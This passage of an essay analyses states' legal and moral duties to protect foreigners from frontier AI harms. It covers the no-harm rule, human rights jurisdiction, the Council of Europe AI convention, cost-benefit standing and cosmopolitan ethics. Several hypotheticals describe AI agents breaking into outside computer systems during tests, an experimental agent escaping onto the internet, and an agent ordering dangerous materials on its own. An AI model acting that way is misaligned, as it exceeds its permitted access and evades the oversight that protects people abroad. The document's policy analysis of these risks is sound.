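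Still, the Corfu Channel case was about mines and sailors, and the 2001 articles list people and property alongside the environment. In the climate opinion, the court said that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions, even though the companies' acts are not its own. An affected state could make the same argument about AI developers. The opinion therefore helps show that a state must regulate private business when the no-harm rule applies, but it does not show that the rule applies to software.

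Governments have agreed on less about harm done through computers. A UN group of government experts declared in 2015 that states should not knowingly allow anyone to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by digital means. The norm was voluntary, and states disagree about whether it reflects a binding rule. According to Digital Watch, the EU, Switzerland and Canada were among those disappointed by how little the draft conclusions of a later five-year round of UN cyber talks said about due diligence. The premise that international law requires states to protect people abroad is therefore strong for deaths and physical damage but weak for lost data.

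Someone can accept all three premises and still dispute the conclusion. Due diligence lets each state choose its methods, so the American government could say that voluntary testing and company safety frameworks are enough. It could add that rules written for Americans often protect Kenyans too.

That last point fails for the 40 countries with obsolete hospitals, as it did with the testing bodies' national mandates. Article 7 requires the assessment to cover harm abroad, and the *Alabama* tribunal did not let Britain use weak domestic law as an excuse. The best-supported conclusion is therefore that a developer state must look for serious physical dangers to people abroad and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A duty to protect foreigners and citizens equally would need another basis.

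Staff of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, write in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they let companies develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. They think this duty covers harm to companies and individuals abroad, whether it results from malfunction or misuse. Chesterman focuses less on what the law already requires and argues that states must take an active part in regulation and agree on prohibitions, for example on AI that nobody can contain.

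### Do human rights treaties follow a model abroad?

The no-harm rule is a duty between states, whereas human rights treaties give rights to individuals. The main treaty on the right to life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, requires each state to ensure the rights of everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has long read this as protecting only people in the country. On that reading, a patient in Nairobi would have no rights against the United States under the Covenant.

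The Human Rights Committee, the expert panel that monitors the treaty, takes a much wider view. In a 2018 general comment, it said that states must regulate activities on their territory, including those of companies based there, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the right to life of people elsewhere. An affected state would want almost exactly this duty. It would cover a Californian developer whose model foreseeably endangered Kenyan patients, though lawyers could dispute whether the effect was "direct" if a criminal had used the model. The Committee's comments carry authority but are not binding.

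Courts have disagreed on this. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in a 2017 opinion on the environment that people abroad can come under a state's jurisdiction if the state has effective control over the activity that harms them. The European Court of Human Rights took a much narrower view in April 2024, when it ruled on a case that six young people from Portugal had brought against 33 countries over climate change. It held that only Portugal had jurisdiction over them, because otherwise almost anyone in the world could bring a claim against a state whose emissions affected them. A Kenyan suing Britain over harm from a model built in London would face the same objection.

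Treaty membership is another obstacle. The United States has joined the Covenant, but China has signed without ratifying it. China has ratified the companion treaty on economic and social rights, which covers health, but the United States has only signed it. The United States also doesn't accept the binding jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court. No human rights court or committee can currently order both of the leading developer states to protect people abroad. Oyarzábal notes that human rights bodies increasingly expect states to regulate companies to prevent violations in other countries, but he treats the legal basis of this duty as an open question.

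### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. Druzin and colleagues call it the first legally binding international treaty on the risks of AI. States outside Europe can join. The United States signed in September 2024, but a state does not have to carry out the treaty until it ratifies it.

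The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence defines its scope by activities and doesn't specify where the people it protects must live. Article 3 covers the whole life of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities. It must also "address risks and impacts" from private companies, but can do so either by applying the convention's own rules or by taking other appropriate measures. A government could therefore regulate private developers much more lightly than its own ministries.

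This open wording protects foreigners less than it seems to, because Article 4 requires parties to protect human rights as existing international and domestic law define them. The convention therefore doesn't settle the dispute over whether those rights extend to people abroad. A party must consider a model's effects on Kenyans if the Human Rights Committee is right, but not if the American reading is right.

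The Council of Europe's AI convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. This condition could bring in an experimental agent that escapes onto the internet, a case the EU's AI Act probably does not cover. But the convention creates no court, so a victim abroad would have to rely on the remedies in a party's own law.

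### An intrusion without physical damage

In the Medicare breach, a model entered a foreign computer and broke nothing. Australia would have trouble invoking the 2001 articles because nobody was hurt and no equipment failed, so it is hard to identify a physical consequence, or perhaps even significant harm.

Australia could instead rely on the broader Corfu Channel rule and argue that the intrusion violated its sovereignty. Governments also disagree about how sovereignty applies to cyberspace. France has said that a cyber intrusion into its systems can breach its sovereignty, while Britain denies that there is a specific sovereignty rule for cyberspace. Most statements on the subject are also about intrusions by other governments, but OpenAI is a private company.

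The UN experts' norm would also be hard to apply because it depends on what the state knew. They explained in 2021 that it applies when a state is aware of a wrongful act or has been notified in good faith, and that it does not require states to monitor all digital activity on their territory. OpenAI did not know about the breach for weeks, and no public evidence suggests that the American government knew in June.

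A similar breach in 2027 would give Australia a stronger case. After the attacks on Hugging Face and the Australian portal, the United States can hardly claim it didn't know that agents in internal tests might break into outside systems. Oyarzábal wants the Commission to study when a state "ought to have known" of a danger, and argues that technological capability raises the standard. If a second agent shut down a hospital's ventilators instead of reading its files, Australia could also point to physical harm.

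### An epidemic that a model helped to start

Suppose someone in Europe uses an American model to make a dangerous virus, and the resulting epidemic kills 20,000 people in Kenya. The harm is plainly significant and physical. Article 2 covers even a low probability of disaster, so the United States could not defend itself by saying the odds had been small.

The link between the model and the deaths is the weak point. The Commission's commentary gives the example of a weapons depot. The articles cover the risk that the depot explodes by accident, but storing weapons does not in itself entail that someone will use them in war. American lawyers would compare releasing a model to storing weapons and say that the deaths came from the criminal's decision. The comparison would favour Kenya if an AI agent had ordered the materials by itself, since that looks much more like an accident at the depot.

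Even in the case of misuse, Kenya can reasonably reply that a company selling a model to the public expects people to use it, so misuse is one of the ordinary risks of the business, and the safeguards exist to prevent it. In Resolution 1540 (2004), the UN Security Council also required all states to adopt effective laws against private groups acquiring biological weapons or helping others to do so. The resolution makes it harder to claim that the crimes of private people are none of a state's concern, although it was not written with chatbots in mind.

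Kenya would still have to show what the United States failed to do. Its best evidence would be that a test had revealed the danger before release and officials had not acted. But the results might be classified, or nobody might have run such a test. If officials had required sensible safeguards and the criminal had found a new way around them, the United States would probably have met its duty, however many people died.

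### Who could bring a claim, and for what?

Only states can sue at the International Court of Justice, and only with the other state's consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it, and the People's Republic of China has never given it. Britain accepts the court's jurisdiction in general but excludes disputes with current and former members of the Commonwealth, which rules out suits by Kenya or Australia. A case against a state where AI models are developed would therefore need a special agreement, as in the Trail Smelter dispute, or a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction.

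Countries that the model has not harmed would find it even harder to sue. The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution by a private association of leading jurists, would let any state act against harm to the high seas, the deep seabed or the atmosphere outside national airspace, which belong to no country. This principle would not help Norway sue on behalf of patients in a Nairobi hospital, because the hospital is in Kenya.

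Individuals have even fewer options. They can complain to the Human Rights Committee only about states that have accepted its complaints procedure, and the United States has not. Otherwise they must rely on their own government or sue the company.

A successful claim could bring an order to stop the breach, assurances that it won't be repeated, and compensation for losses that can be valued in money. Compensation is uncertain when the breach is a failure to prevent harm. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had failed in its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. It awarded Bosnia no money, because Bosnia had not shown that proper efforts by Serbia would have averted the killings. Kenya would face the same question about whether a filter would have stopped the attacker.

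A state that wins an award may also struggle to collect it. The court ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947 in 1949, but the two countries did not settle the matter until 1992. The Security Council can enforce the court's judgments, but the United States and China could veto enforcement. An injured state may take countermeasures by suspending some of its own obligations to the state in breach, such as trade concessions. This could easily do a small country more harm than good.

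The International Court of Justice can give an advisory opinion without the consent of the states concerned. The UN General Assembly can request one by majority vote, as it did on climate change in 2023 after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state of about 300,000 people. Affected states could ask the court whether the no-harm rule applies to frontier AI and what care it requires of developer states. The opinion would not be binding and might take two years or more. It could also go against them, for instance by limiting the duty to physical damage. But if the court said that developer states must assess the dangers to people abroad, Kenya could cite the opinion when asking Washington for test results, even if it had no data centre to use as leverage.

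## Should a regulator count costs and benefits that fall on foreigners?

International law gives the US government a reason to look for dangers to people in Kenya, but it doesn't determine how much weight a Kenyan death should get against the cost of a safety rule. Regulators often use cost-benefit analysis to decide such questions. They put a money value on all of a rule's effects and adopt the rule if the benefits exceed the costs. To do this, they must first decide whose gains and losses to count.

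### Who has standing?

A person has standing in a cost-benefit analysis if the analysis counts that person's gains and losses. American agencies normally count the benefits to people in the jurisdiction that bears the cost, according to *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits* (Gayer and Viscusi, 2016). After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, researchers estimated how much the damage mattered to Americans, but not to Canadians or Japanese. In the same year, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most asbestos products, and its analysis left out the ban's cost to Canada, which mined asbestos. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991 for other reasons, but agreed that the agency did not have to consider people outside the United States.

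Whether a cost counts can depend more on where it falls than on the nationality of whoever bears it. Howard and Schwartz point out in *Think Global* that when American officials write fuel-economy rules, they count Toyota's costs in the United States equally with Ford's. A Japanese carmaker with a plant in Kentucky therefore has standing that a patient in Nairobi lacks.

Giving foreigners standing also differs from counting Americans' altruism toward them. Suppose Americans would pay $50 million a year to protect hospitals in Kenya. A purely national analysis can include that sum because it measures what Americans want, but the analysis still gives no weight to the patients' own interests. Gayer and Viscusi accept that altruism could justify giving foreign benefits a fraction of their full weight, since people usually spend far less on others than on themselves.

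Economic theory doesn't settle whose costs and benefits a regulator should count. Legal Planet's *Whose Benefits Count?* (2014) treats the choice as a policy decision. Gayer and Viscusi, who favour counting only domestic effects, look to statutes and a society's ethical consensus for the answer.

### A measure that costs $300 million

Suppose a safety measure, such as compulsory outside testing of frontier models, costs the developer state $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a particular disaster by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9%. The disaster would cost the world $1 trillion, including a monetary value for the deaths. The measure's expected benefit is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year.

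Suppose a safety measure costs the regulating country $300 million and prevents $1 billion in losses worldwide. Under a global count, the benefits exceed the costs by $700 million. Under a national count, the measure passes only if at least 30% of the prevented losses would have fallen at home. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so if losses were proportional to output, the American benefit would be about $250 million and the measure would fail. Britain's benefit would be around $30 million.

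In general, let *C* be the cost to the developer state, *B* the expected benefit to the world, *s* the share of that benefit that falls at home, and *w*, as before, the weight on harm to people abroad. The measure passes if

*B* × [*s* + *w* × (1 − *s*)] ≥ *C*.

With *s* at 25%, the measure passes once *w* reaches about 0.07, so an American regulator who valued a dollar of foreign loss at seven cents would reach the same decision as one who valued it in full. A British regulator would need a weight of about 0.28 for the measure to pass.

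Counting foreign costs and benefits does not always favour the stricter rule. Gayer and Viscusi insist that analysts who include foreign benefits must also include foreign costs. Suppose the measure also delays models that people abroad would have used, and the delay costs them $800 million a year. The global benefit is still $1 billion, but the global cost is now $1.1 billion, so the measure fails. A state that counted only domestic effects, and expected 40% of the disaster's losses to fall at home, would count $400 million of benefit against $300 million of cost and adopt the measure.

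### Ten states face the same choice

In a hypothetical case with no foreign costs, ten equal states can each adopt a measure that costs the adopting state $300 million and brings the world $1 billion, of which each state receives $100 million. The $900 million that goes to the other nine states is an externality, an effect on people other than those who decide.

| States that act | Net gain of each state that acts | Net gain of each state that does not | Net gain of the world |
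|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$200 million | $100 million | $700 million |
| 3 | $0 | $300 million | $2.1 billion |
| 9 | $600 million | $900 million | $6.3 billion |
| 10 | $700 million | (none) | $7 billion |

A state that acts alone loses $200 million, but if all ten states act, each gains $700 million. However many others act, a state is $200 million better off not acting. If the other nine act, for example, the tenth gains $900 million at no cost. If every regulator counts only domestic costs and benefits, no state acts and each forgoes the $700 million.

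If *m* of *n* equal states act, each state that acts gains *mB*/*n* − *C*. The trap exists whenever *B*/*n* < *C* < *B*, that is, when the measure costs more than one state's share of the benefit but less than the world's total.

This assumes that the states are equal, everyone knows the probabilities, and each state pays its own costs. It also assumes that each measure removes a separate part of the risk, so the total risk must be at least one percentage point a year, and that the states choose once, without reacting to one another.

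*Which Social Cost of Carbon?* (Kotchen 2018) relaxes two of these assumptions in a more general model. If the states face the choice every year, each can threaten to stop cooperating as soon as another does. A state that cheats then gains an extra $200 million once and loses $700 million in every later year. Under Kotchen's condition, the threat is enough to deter cheating if each state values a dollar next year at more than about 22 cents today. But the threat works only if states can see who has cheated, and it is harder to find out whether a country's officials seriously tested a model than to measure its coal consumption.

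Agreement is harder when losses are unequal. If all ten states acted, a state that would otherwise suffer only 2% of the losses would gain $200 million, less than the $300 million it would pay. The other nine could easily compensate it, but without compensation it has no selfish reason to join.

Far fewer than ten states may need to take part, because companies do most frontier training under American or Chinese law. Suppose each of the two would bear 20% of the losses. Either would lose $100 million by acting alone, but each would gain $100 million if both acted, even if no other country contributed. An agreement between just these two could therefore pay for itself while also protecting billions of people in other countries.

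### The price of a ton of carbon

Governments have argued about standing in most detail over climate policy. The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. From 2010, American agencies used common estimates of worldwide damage, with a central figure of about $40 for a ton emitted in 2015. Kotchen averages three models and estimates the damage to the United States at $4.24. The government's working group estimated that 7% to 23% of the worldwide damage would fall on the United States. It took the low figure from one model and the high figure from America's share of world output, and called the range "highly speculative".

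Counting only domestic benefits could reverse the result of a cost-benefit analysis. In 2014 the EPA proposed limits on carbon dioxide from existing power plants, with estimated climate benefits of $30 billion in 2030 and compliance costs of $7.3 billion. Gayer and Viscusi calculate that only $2.1 billion to $6.9 billion of those benefits would go to Americans, less than the cost. The rule's total domestic benefits still exceeded its costs, because cutting emissions would also reduce soot and ozone in American air.

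In 2015 the US Forest Service considered opening land in Colorado to new coal mines. Its draft analysis found the plan acceptable when counting only damage to Americans, but found that doing nothing might be better when counting damage to everyone. The service proposed going ahead. Howard and Schwartz report that after criticism it dropped the domestic figures, but also lowered its estimate of the emissions and still recommended the mines.

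Counting effects on foreigners often made no difference to the outcome. For its car fuel-economy standards, the EPA claimed $444 billion in benefits against $192 billion in costs, and only $46.4 billion of the benefits were climate benefits. Without them, the rule's benefits would still have exceeded its costs. The same may be true of some AI rules. Better security for model weights protects foreign hospitals, but it also protects an American company from theft.

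Gayer and Viscusi compare the climate with a river that flows through several American states. An upstream state has little reason to clean the water for people downstream, but the federal government can pay it to do more. No world government pays the United States to cut emissions, so Americans would bear the whole cost for a small share of the benefit. They also worry about setting a precedent for agencies to count foreigners in every policy, which would redirect a great deal of money in ways that the voters who pay had not approved.

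Howard and Schwartz answer that Americans gain when other countries count globally. They estimate that foreign climate policies had saved the United States at least $60 billion, and perhaps $231 billion, in five years, and argue that an American figure counting only domestic harm could put such policies at risk. The estimate shows how much the United States has at stake, but not how much foreign governments' decisions depended on American accounting. Canada followed the American figures, but Sweden, Germany and Britain had developed their own, so they might well have acted anyway.

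In Kotchen's model, each ton of emissions does $4.24 of damage at home and $35.76 abroad. Self-interest would justify using exactly the global figure of $40 if each ton cut in America led other countries to cut about 8.4 tons, the ratio of foreign to domestic damage. That is a lot to expect, but a weaker response would still justify a figure above $4.24. In the ten-state example, a full global count assumes that one state's action leads all nine others to act, but the state breaks even if only two follow.

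### Official guidance in Washington, London and Brussels

American agencies follow a White House manual called Circular A-4 when they analyse major rules. Under the 2003 version, they focus on "citizens and residents of the United States" and report any effects abroad separately. In November 2023 the Biden administration issued a new version that let agencies include people abroad in the main analysis in some cases, such as when doing so might prompt other countries to do the same. CPAC, a conservative campaign group, objected that its criticisms had gone unheeded and that the circular still weighed global benefits against domestic costs.

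President Trump withdrew the new version through his order of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025). Susan Dudley, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under George W. Bush, describes this as a return to the 2003 circular, and called it "the right thing to do" in E&E News' *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*. *Climate Change Cosmopolitanism* recounts that Obama and Biden chose the global carbon figure, while Trump chose the domestic one.

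British practice has also centred on the home population. Under the 2003 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's appraisal manual, officials were to quantify significant effects on non-residents separately and generally reject proposals with a net cost to the UK, even if the world as a whole would gain. Carbon was an exception in practice. Since 2009, officials have valued a ton of carbon by the cost of meeting the country's emissions targets. Analysts therefore do not have to decide whether damage to foreigners counts, because that choice is already built into the targets.

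The European Commission's 2009 guidelines required analysts to identify effects inside and outside the EU, but let them decide whether to include the foreign effects in the final comparison, as long as they explained how they had treated those effects.

Under the 2003 American circular, analysts of the $300 million measure would count about $250 million of benefit in the main total and report $750 million separately. British analysts following the 2003 Green Book would find a large net cost to the UK and probably reject the measure. Analysts in Brussels could accept or reject it. Officials may consider harm abroad under all three approaches, but they could ignore it more easily in Washington or London than in Brussels.

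### Can national interest justify a wider count?

Supporters of a wider count often appeal to the regulating state's own interest rather than to morality. Their main argument is reciprocity. If one state counts harm to another's people, the other may do the same, and both escape the trap in the table. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein finds this convincing, and argues in Porchlight's *Climate Justice in Theory and Practice* that all nations would lose if each used its domestic carbon figure.

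Moving from domestic figures to the global one probably would not benefit all nations. In Kotchen's simulation, the move cut world emissions by 22% and India gained the most, but China, South Africa and the region he calls Eurasia ended up worse off without compensation. Gayer and Viscusi add that American cuts might encourage other governments to relax their own controls, in which case reciprocity would be negative. The same could happen with AI if stricter rules at home sent risky work to countries with weaker ones. The $300 million measure would still pass a global count if such moves undid less than 70% of its benefit.

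Reciprocity also does little for people whose governments have nothing to offer in return. The United States might count Chinese deaths if China counted American ones, because each has companies that could endanger the other. Kenya couldn't offer the same exchange because it has no frontier developer to restrain. The US Clean Air Act already requires a form of reciprocity. When American pollution endangers people in a foreign country, that country can take part in hearings only if it gives the United States essentially the same rights.

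Harm abroad can also hurt people at home. Howard and Schwartz mention effects through trade, security, migration and disease, and argue that domestic carbon figures are too low because they leave most of these out. Even small effects can change a decision. In the $300 million example, the United States is $50 million short of the threshold, so the measure would pass if Americans eventually lost one dollar for every fifteen lost abroad.

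But this still counts foreigners' deaths only for their effects at home. It would justify a lot of spending to prevent an epidemic but very little to protect the 40 poor countries with obsolete hospital systems, because an attack there would hardly affect American trade.

The argument from citizens and assets abroad fits most easily into existing practice, since the 2003 circular covers citizens as well as residents. Effects on an American teacher in Nairobi should count, and so should effects on an American pension fund that owns shares in a Kenyan bank. The State Department has estimated that about 9 million Americans live abroad. They are only about 0.1% of the people outside the United States, so counting them would rarely change a result.

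Investments are worth much more, but they make an odd basis for safety policy. An attack on a Nairobi hospital would count if American investors owned the building, but not if the hospital were public. Consistency would also require excluding losses inside the United States that fall on foreign owners, whereas American agencies count Toyota's losses there the same way they count Ford's.

### Is AI safety a global public good?

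The logic of the ten states applies to any public good, which economists define as something one person can use without leaving less for others and nobody can be kept from using. A stable climate is a global example. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), sixteen researchers from institutions including Oxford and Tsinghua ask whether AI safety is another.

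The term "global public good" best fits the protection that safeguards provide. If safeguards keep a model from helping anyone start an epidemic, people in Kenya benefit whether or not they paid, without making people in Britain any less safe. The term also fits much of the knowledge behind the safeguards, such as testing methods and incident response plans. Companies bear the cost of this work but can't charge everyone who benefits, so Blomquist and colleagues expect them to do too little of it.

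The resources used to produce safety are harder to share than safety itself. Two laboratories can't use the same computer chips or the same engineer's time at once, and a company can keep a testing tool secret. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a government may refuse to share a technique for understanding a model's inner workings if a rival could use it to build a better model. Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling safety a shared global task may obscure the responsibility of the few companies and states that create most of the danger.

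The carbon precedent also gives much weaker support for a global count when harm is contained than when it isn't. A health ministry can require safe medical chatbots for its own patients while the country next door does nothing, so the safety of those chatbots is at most a national public good. By contrast, *Social cost of carbon*, a letter to *Science* by Guivarch and colleagues (2016), argues that climate change is a special case because a ton of carbon does the same damage wherever someone emits it.

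The table assumes that states' contributions to safety add up. For some dangers, safety may instead depend on the weakest link, so that one careless state ruins everyone's efforts. If nine states each spent $300 million and the tenth didn't, the nine would have wasted their money, and the tenth would gain by joining them. No state has a reason to free-ride in that case, but each has to trust all the others to contribute before it spends anything.

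A single scientific breakthrough can benefit every country. If a reliable method for detecting dangerous behaviour cost $300 million to develop, a country that stood to gain at least that much from it could sensibly pay for it alone. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "privileged group" for states in this position. In such cases, counting only domestic costs and benefits can be enough to protect people abroad, provided the country shares the method.

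### Sums without a known probability

The example's figure of 0.1 percentage points is invented, and a real regulator would struggle to find a better one. Engineers can estimate the chance of a flood from records of past floods, but no frontier model has caused a trillion-dollar disaster, so regulators have no similar record to use. Company and government tests show what a model can do, but not how often someone will try it or how often the attempt will succeed.

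If one expert thinks the measure cuts the yearly risk by 0.001 percentage points and another thinks it cuts it by a full point, their estimates of the global benefit are $10 million and $10 billion. A regulator would learn almost nothing about whether the measure had worked from ten years without a disaster, because the chance of that is about 90% if the yearly risk is 1% and about 91% if it is 0.9%. The size of the loss is just as uncertain, and if the disaster could cost $10 trillion, every benefit in the example is ten times larger.

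Carbon analysts face a milder version of this problem. Gayer and Viscusi cite a range from the UN's climate panel of a few dollars to several hundred dollars a ton, which they note is much wider than the gap between the domestic and global American figures. For AI, too, a guess about probability may affect the answer far more than the choice of whom to count.

Regulators can still ask how large a cut in the risk would justify the cost. Under a global count, the $300 million measure breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of disaster by 0.03 percentage points. Under an American count, which includes only the quarter of losses that fall at home, it has to cut the chance by 0.12 points. The choice of count changes the decision only if the cut falls between those two figures, so officials don't have to settle whether to count foreigners if every plausible estimate lies outside that range.

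Publishing both thresholds would also answer a complaint from opponents of global carbon figures. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an argument in 2023 that the EPA should report the benefits to Americans as well as to the world, so that those who pay know what they get. If an AI regulator published both figures, Americans could see how much of the measure's value depended on counting people abroad, and Kenyans could see whether a national count had left them unprotected.

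## May a government put its own people first?

Even if officials knew every cost and probability exactly, they would still have to choose the weight *w* for harm to people abroad. Most people think a government should care more about its own population than about anyone else's, much as parents should care more about their own children. Philosophers have debated this for decades, usually in discussions of poverty and foreign aid, but their arguments are also relevant to a regulator deciding whether a company may release a model.

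The argument for priority uses the idea of a special duty, which someone owes to particular people because of a relationship with them. It runs as follows:

1. A government owes special duties to its own members.
2. These duties allow it to give extra weight to its members' safety.
3. It may use that weight when it decides how strictly to regulate a developer.
4. It may therefore regulate less strictly when the danger falls mainly on people abroad.

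If the argument works, it justifies giving foreigners' interests a weight below 1, but not a weight of 0. A mother may pay for her own daughter's piano lessons and not for the neighbour's, but she may not injure the neighbour's daughter for her own daughter's benefit.

### Why would a government owe its own people more?

A state forces its citizens to obey its laws and claims to make those laws in their name. Nagel (2005) argues in *The Problem of Global Justice* that citizens, unlike outsiders, can therefore demand a justification for the inequalities the laws produce. A translator in Ohio who lost her job to a model could use this argument to claim a share of the wealth that American AI companies create, but a translator in Nairobi who lost hers to the same model could not.

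But Nagel's argument is about income and opportunity. He thinks we owe everyone relief from extreme suffering and protection of their basic rights, whether or not we share a state with them. His view might explain why Americans may keep more of the profits from AI, but it does little to explain why a death in a Nairobi market should count for less than one in Ohio.

National ties are another possible reason for a government to put its own people first. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, argues that an attachment can create special duties if it is valuable in itself and doesn't rest on injustice, which excludes loyalty to a criminal gang. He thinks nations pass this test because national identity matters to people and helps them run a democracy and support one another. *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality* recounts the philosopher Nils Holtug's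 objection that, unlike people in a small village, we have personal relations with only a tiny fraction of our compatriots. Miller also limits the priority given to compatriots by accepting an obligation to secure foreigners' basic human rights. A Carnegie Council reviewer asks why someone who bases this obligation on human need should limit it to basic rights.

Goodin (1988) argues in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* that compatriots are not special in any deep sense, and that everyone has a general duty to protect everyone else. If hundreds of people on a beach all swam out to one drowning man, they would get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. National borders similarly assign each person a government that is responsible for protecting them.

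This ground no longer holds when the assigned protector can't do the job. If a clerk forgets to assign a hospital patient to a doctor, all the hospital's doctors become responsible for that patient. Goodin thinks other states have the same kind of responsibility for people whose own state is unwilling or unable to protect them. Kenya's government can run clinics and police forces, but it can't order changes to a model in California. When that model threatens uncontained harm, Kenyans are in the same position as the unassigned patient.

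Goodin adds that this duty falls on states as a group and not on any particular one. His own beach example suggests that it can still fall on one state when no other can act. If only one person can reach the drowning man, the general duty to rescue becomes that person's duty. When a company builds and runs a model under American law, usually only the American government can order the company to hold it back everywhere, so by the same reasoning that government could not leave the problem to Norway.

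The political theorist Richard Vernon offers another reason for a government to put its own people first, but it works against that priority when applied to AI. According to a Carnegie Council review, he argues that citizens owe one another special protection because they are complicit in exposing one another to risks, such as abuse by officials and accidents on public roads. But a country that hosts a frontier developer also creates risks for outsiders. If the duty comes from creating risk, Americans owe some of this protection to Kenyans too.

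### The cosmopolitan reply

Cosmopolitans hold that people's basic moral claims don't depend on their nationality. Peter Singer gave the best-known argument in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He argued that we ought to wade into a pond to save a drowning child, even if we get our clothes muddy, and concluded that we should also help a stranger ten thousand miles away, because distance makes no moral difference.

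Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, proposes accepting a special duty only if we can defend it from an impartial point of view. Strong feeling is not enough, because people once felt as strongly about putting their own race first as many now feel about their compatriots. Parents' favouritism towards their own children passes this test. Some early Israeli kibbutzim, or collective farms, raised all their children together and frowned on parents who showed special affection for their own, but mothers still crept into the nursery at night to kiss them. Suppressing that love would have serious drawbacks and would probably leave the children worse off.

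Singer thinks the case for favouring compatriots is much weaker. He sees some merit in Goodin's argument from efficiency, but money can do far more good abroad, because a sum that would barely support a family in a rich country for a month can be three times the average annual income in a poor one. The same may be true of safety work, such as adding obsolete hospital systems to a cyber test.

Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge reach a similar conclusion by extending the work of John Rawls. Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it, so that nobody could favour their own class or talents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* explains the objection that Rawls applied this test only within a state, although the country someone is born in is also a matter of luck. People choosing an AI safety rule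 this way would know they had only about a 4% chance of being American, so they would hardly choose one that counted only American deaths.

Defenders of national ties can answer that luck doesn't make a relationship irrelevant, since nobody chooses their parents either. Nationality might therefore matter, but it doesn't follow that it affects whether a company may endanger someone.

Miller also argues that a purely cosmopolitan morality would lack the motivation that national solidarity provides. This is a serious objection to asking voters for large transfers of money. It is weaker against a rule that makes a company test its model in Swahili, because the rule would cost most voters almost nothing.

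### Smoke, vaccines and models

Many defenders of priority agree with cosmopolitans that a government may not harm outsiders to benefit its own people. Miller argues that a government may favour its members when it provides resources or protects people from third parties, but it may not itself violate foreigners' basic rights, even to benefit its members significantly.

Goodin goes further and argues that states must sometimes treat foreigners better than citizens. He takes long-standing legal rules as a rough guide to what people think is right. Under these rules, for example, a government may let factory fumes damage its own citizens' property but not property across a border. He also cites an American law that capped a nuclear operator's liability for an accident at $560 million. If a reactor in Detroit had polluted Canada, international law would not have let the cap limit what Canadians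 could recover.

Goodin's explanation is that a government may require its citizens to make occasional sacrifices for schemes that benefit them all, but foreigners are not part of those schemes. By the same reasoning, Congress could perhaps ask Americans to accept some danger from frontier models in return for cheaper medicine and higher wages. It would have less right to ask this of Kenyans who get neither.

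So the argument for priority depends on whether allowing a dangerous release harms people abroad or only fails to aid them. Compare three cases:

- **Smoke:** a government lets a factory operate although its smoke drifts over the border and poisons people there.
- **Vaccine:** during an epidemic that it did not cause, a government keeps a vaccine for its own citizens, and people abroad die of the disease.
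- **Model:** a government lets a company release a model whose safeguards stop attacks on modern hospital systems but not on the obsolete ones still in use abroad. Criminals use the model against those systems, and patients die.

If the country and its companies had done nothing, the smoke would not have poisoned anyone, but people would still have died for lack of the vaccine. The smoke is therefore a harm, and keeping the vaccine is a failure to aid. *Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism* describes the kind of conflict in the vaccine case, between a person who needs a scarce resource more and one with a special claim to it. Interfering with other people's purchases would be different. When Italy blocked AstraZeneca's shipment of 250,000 COVID-19 vaccine doses to Australia in March 2021, it came closer to taking something away from Australians than to refusing them a gift.

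The model case resembles the smoke, provided that the criminals could not have carried out the attack without the model. The company released the danger along with the safeguards, so it cannot defend itself by saying that safeguards are a benefit, like the vaccine, which it gave to some people and not others. Similarly, a haulier who sends lorries into the mountains with brakes that work only on flat roads endangers the villagers there, as well as denying them the benefit of good brakes.

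Critics could object that the company released the model, while the government only failed to stop it. This matters on Miller's view, because he lets a government favour its members when it protects people from third parties. A government that allows a release doesn't attack anyone, unlike NATO in its 1999 intervention in Kosovo, which Singer mentions. NATO relied on air strikes and lost nobody in combat, but about 300 Kosovar, 209 Serb and three Chinese civilians died.

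The objection would apply to the smoke too, since a private company may own the factory. The government is more than a bystander because it claims sole authority over its territory. Kenya can't send police to California to shut down a dangerous model, and the American government would stop Kenya if it tried. A government that prevents others from protecting themselves at the source can't reasonably say that the danger is none of its business. It is less guilty than the attacker, but its position is quite different from that of a country that merely declines to send help.

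The criminal's role is a better reason for doubt, as it was in the legal argument, because somebody has to decide to attack a hospital, whereas smoke drifts by itself. Even so, a company that releases a model knowing its safeguards won't stop a certain attack bears some responsibility for making that attack possible, and so does a government that knowingly allows the release.

A duty not to harm can't forbid every risk, because aircraft could then never fly over foreign villages. A more sensible requirement is that a government should not let its companies expose foreigners to a danger that it would refuse to impose on its own people for the same benefit. Officials should therefore block the model that would let attackers kill 5,000 people in 40 poor countries if they would have blocked it had those people lived in Ohio. In effect, this sets *w* at 1 for harm but allows a lower weight when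 a government gives aid.

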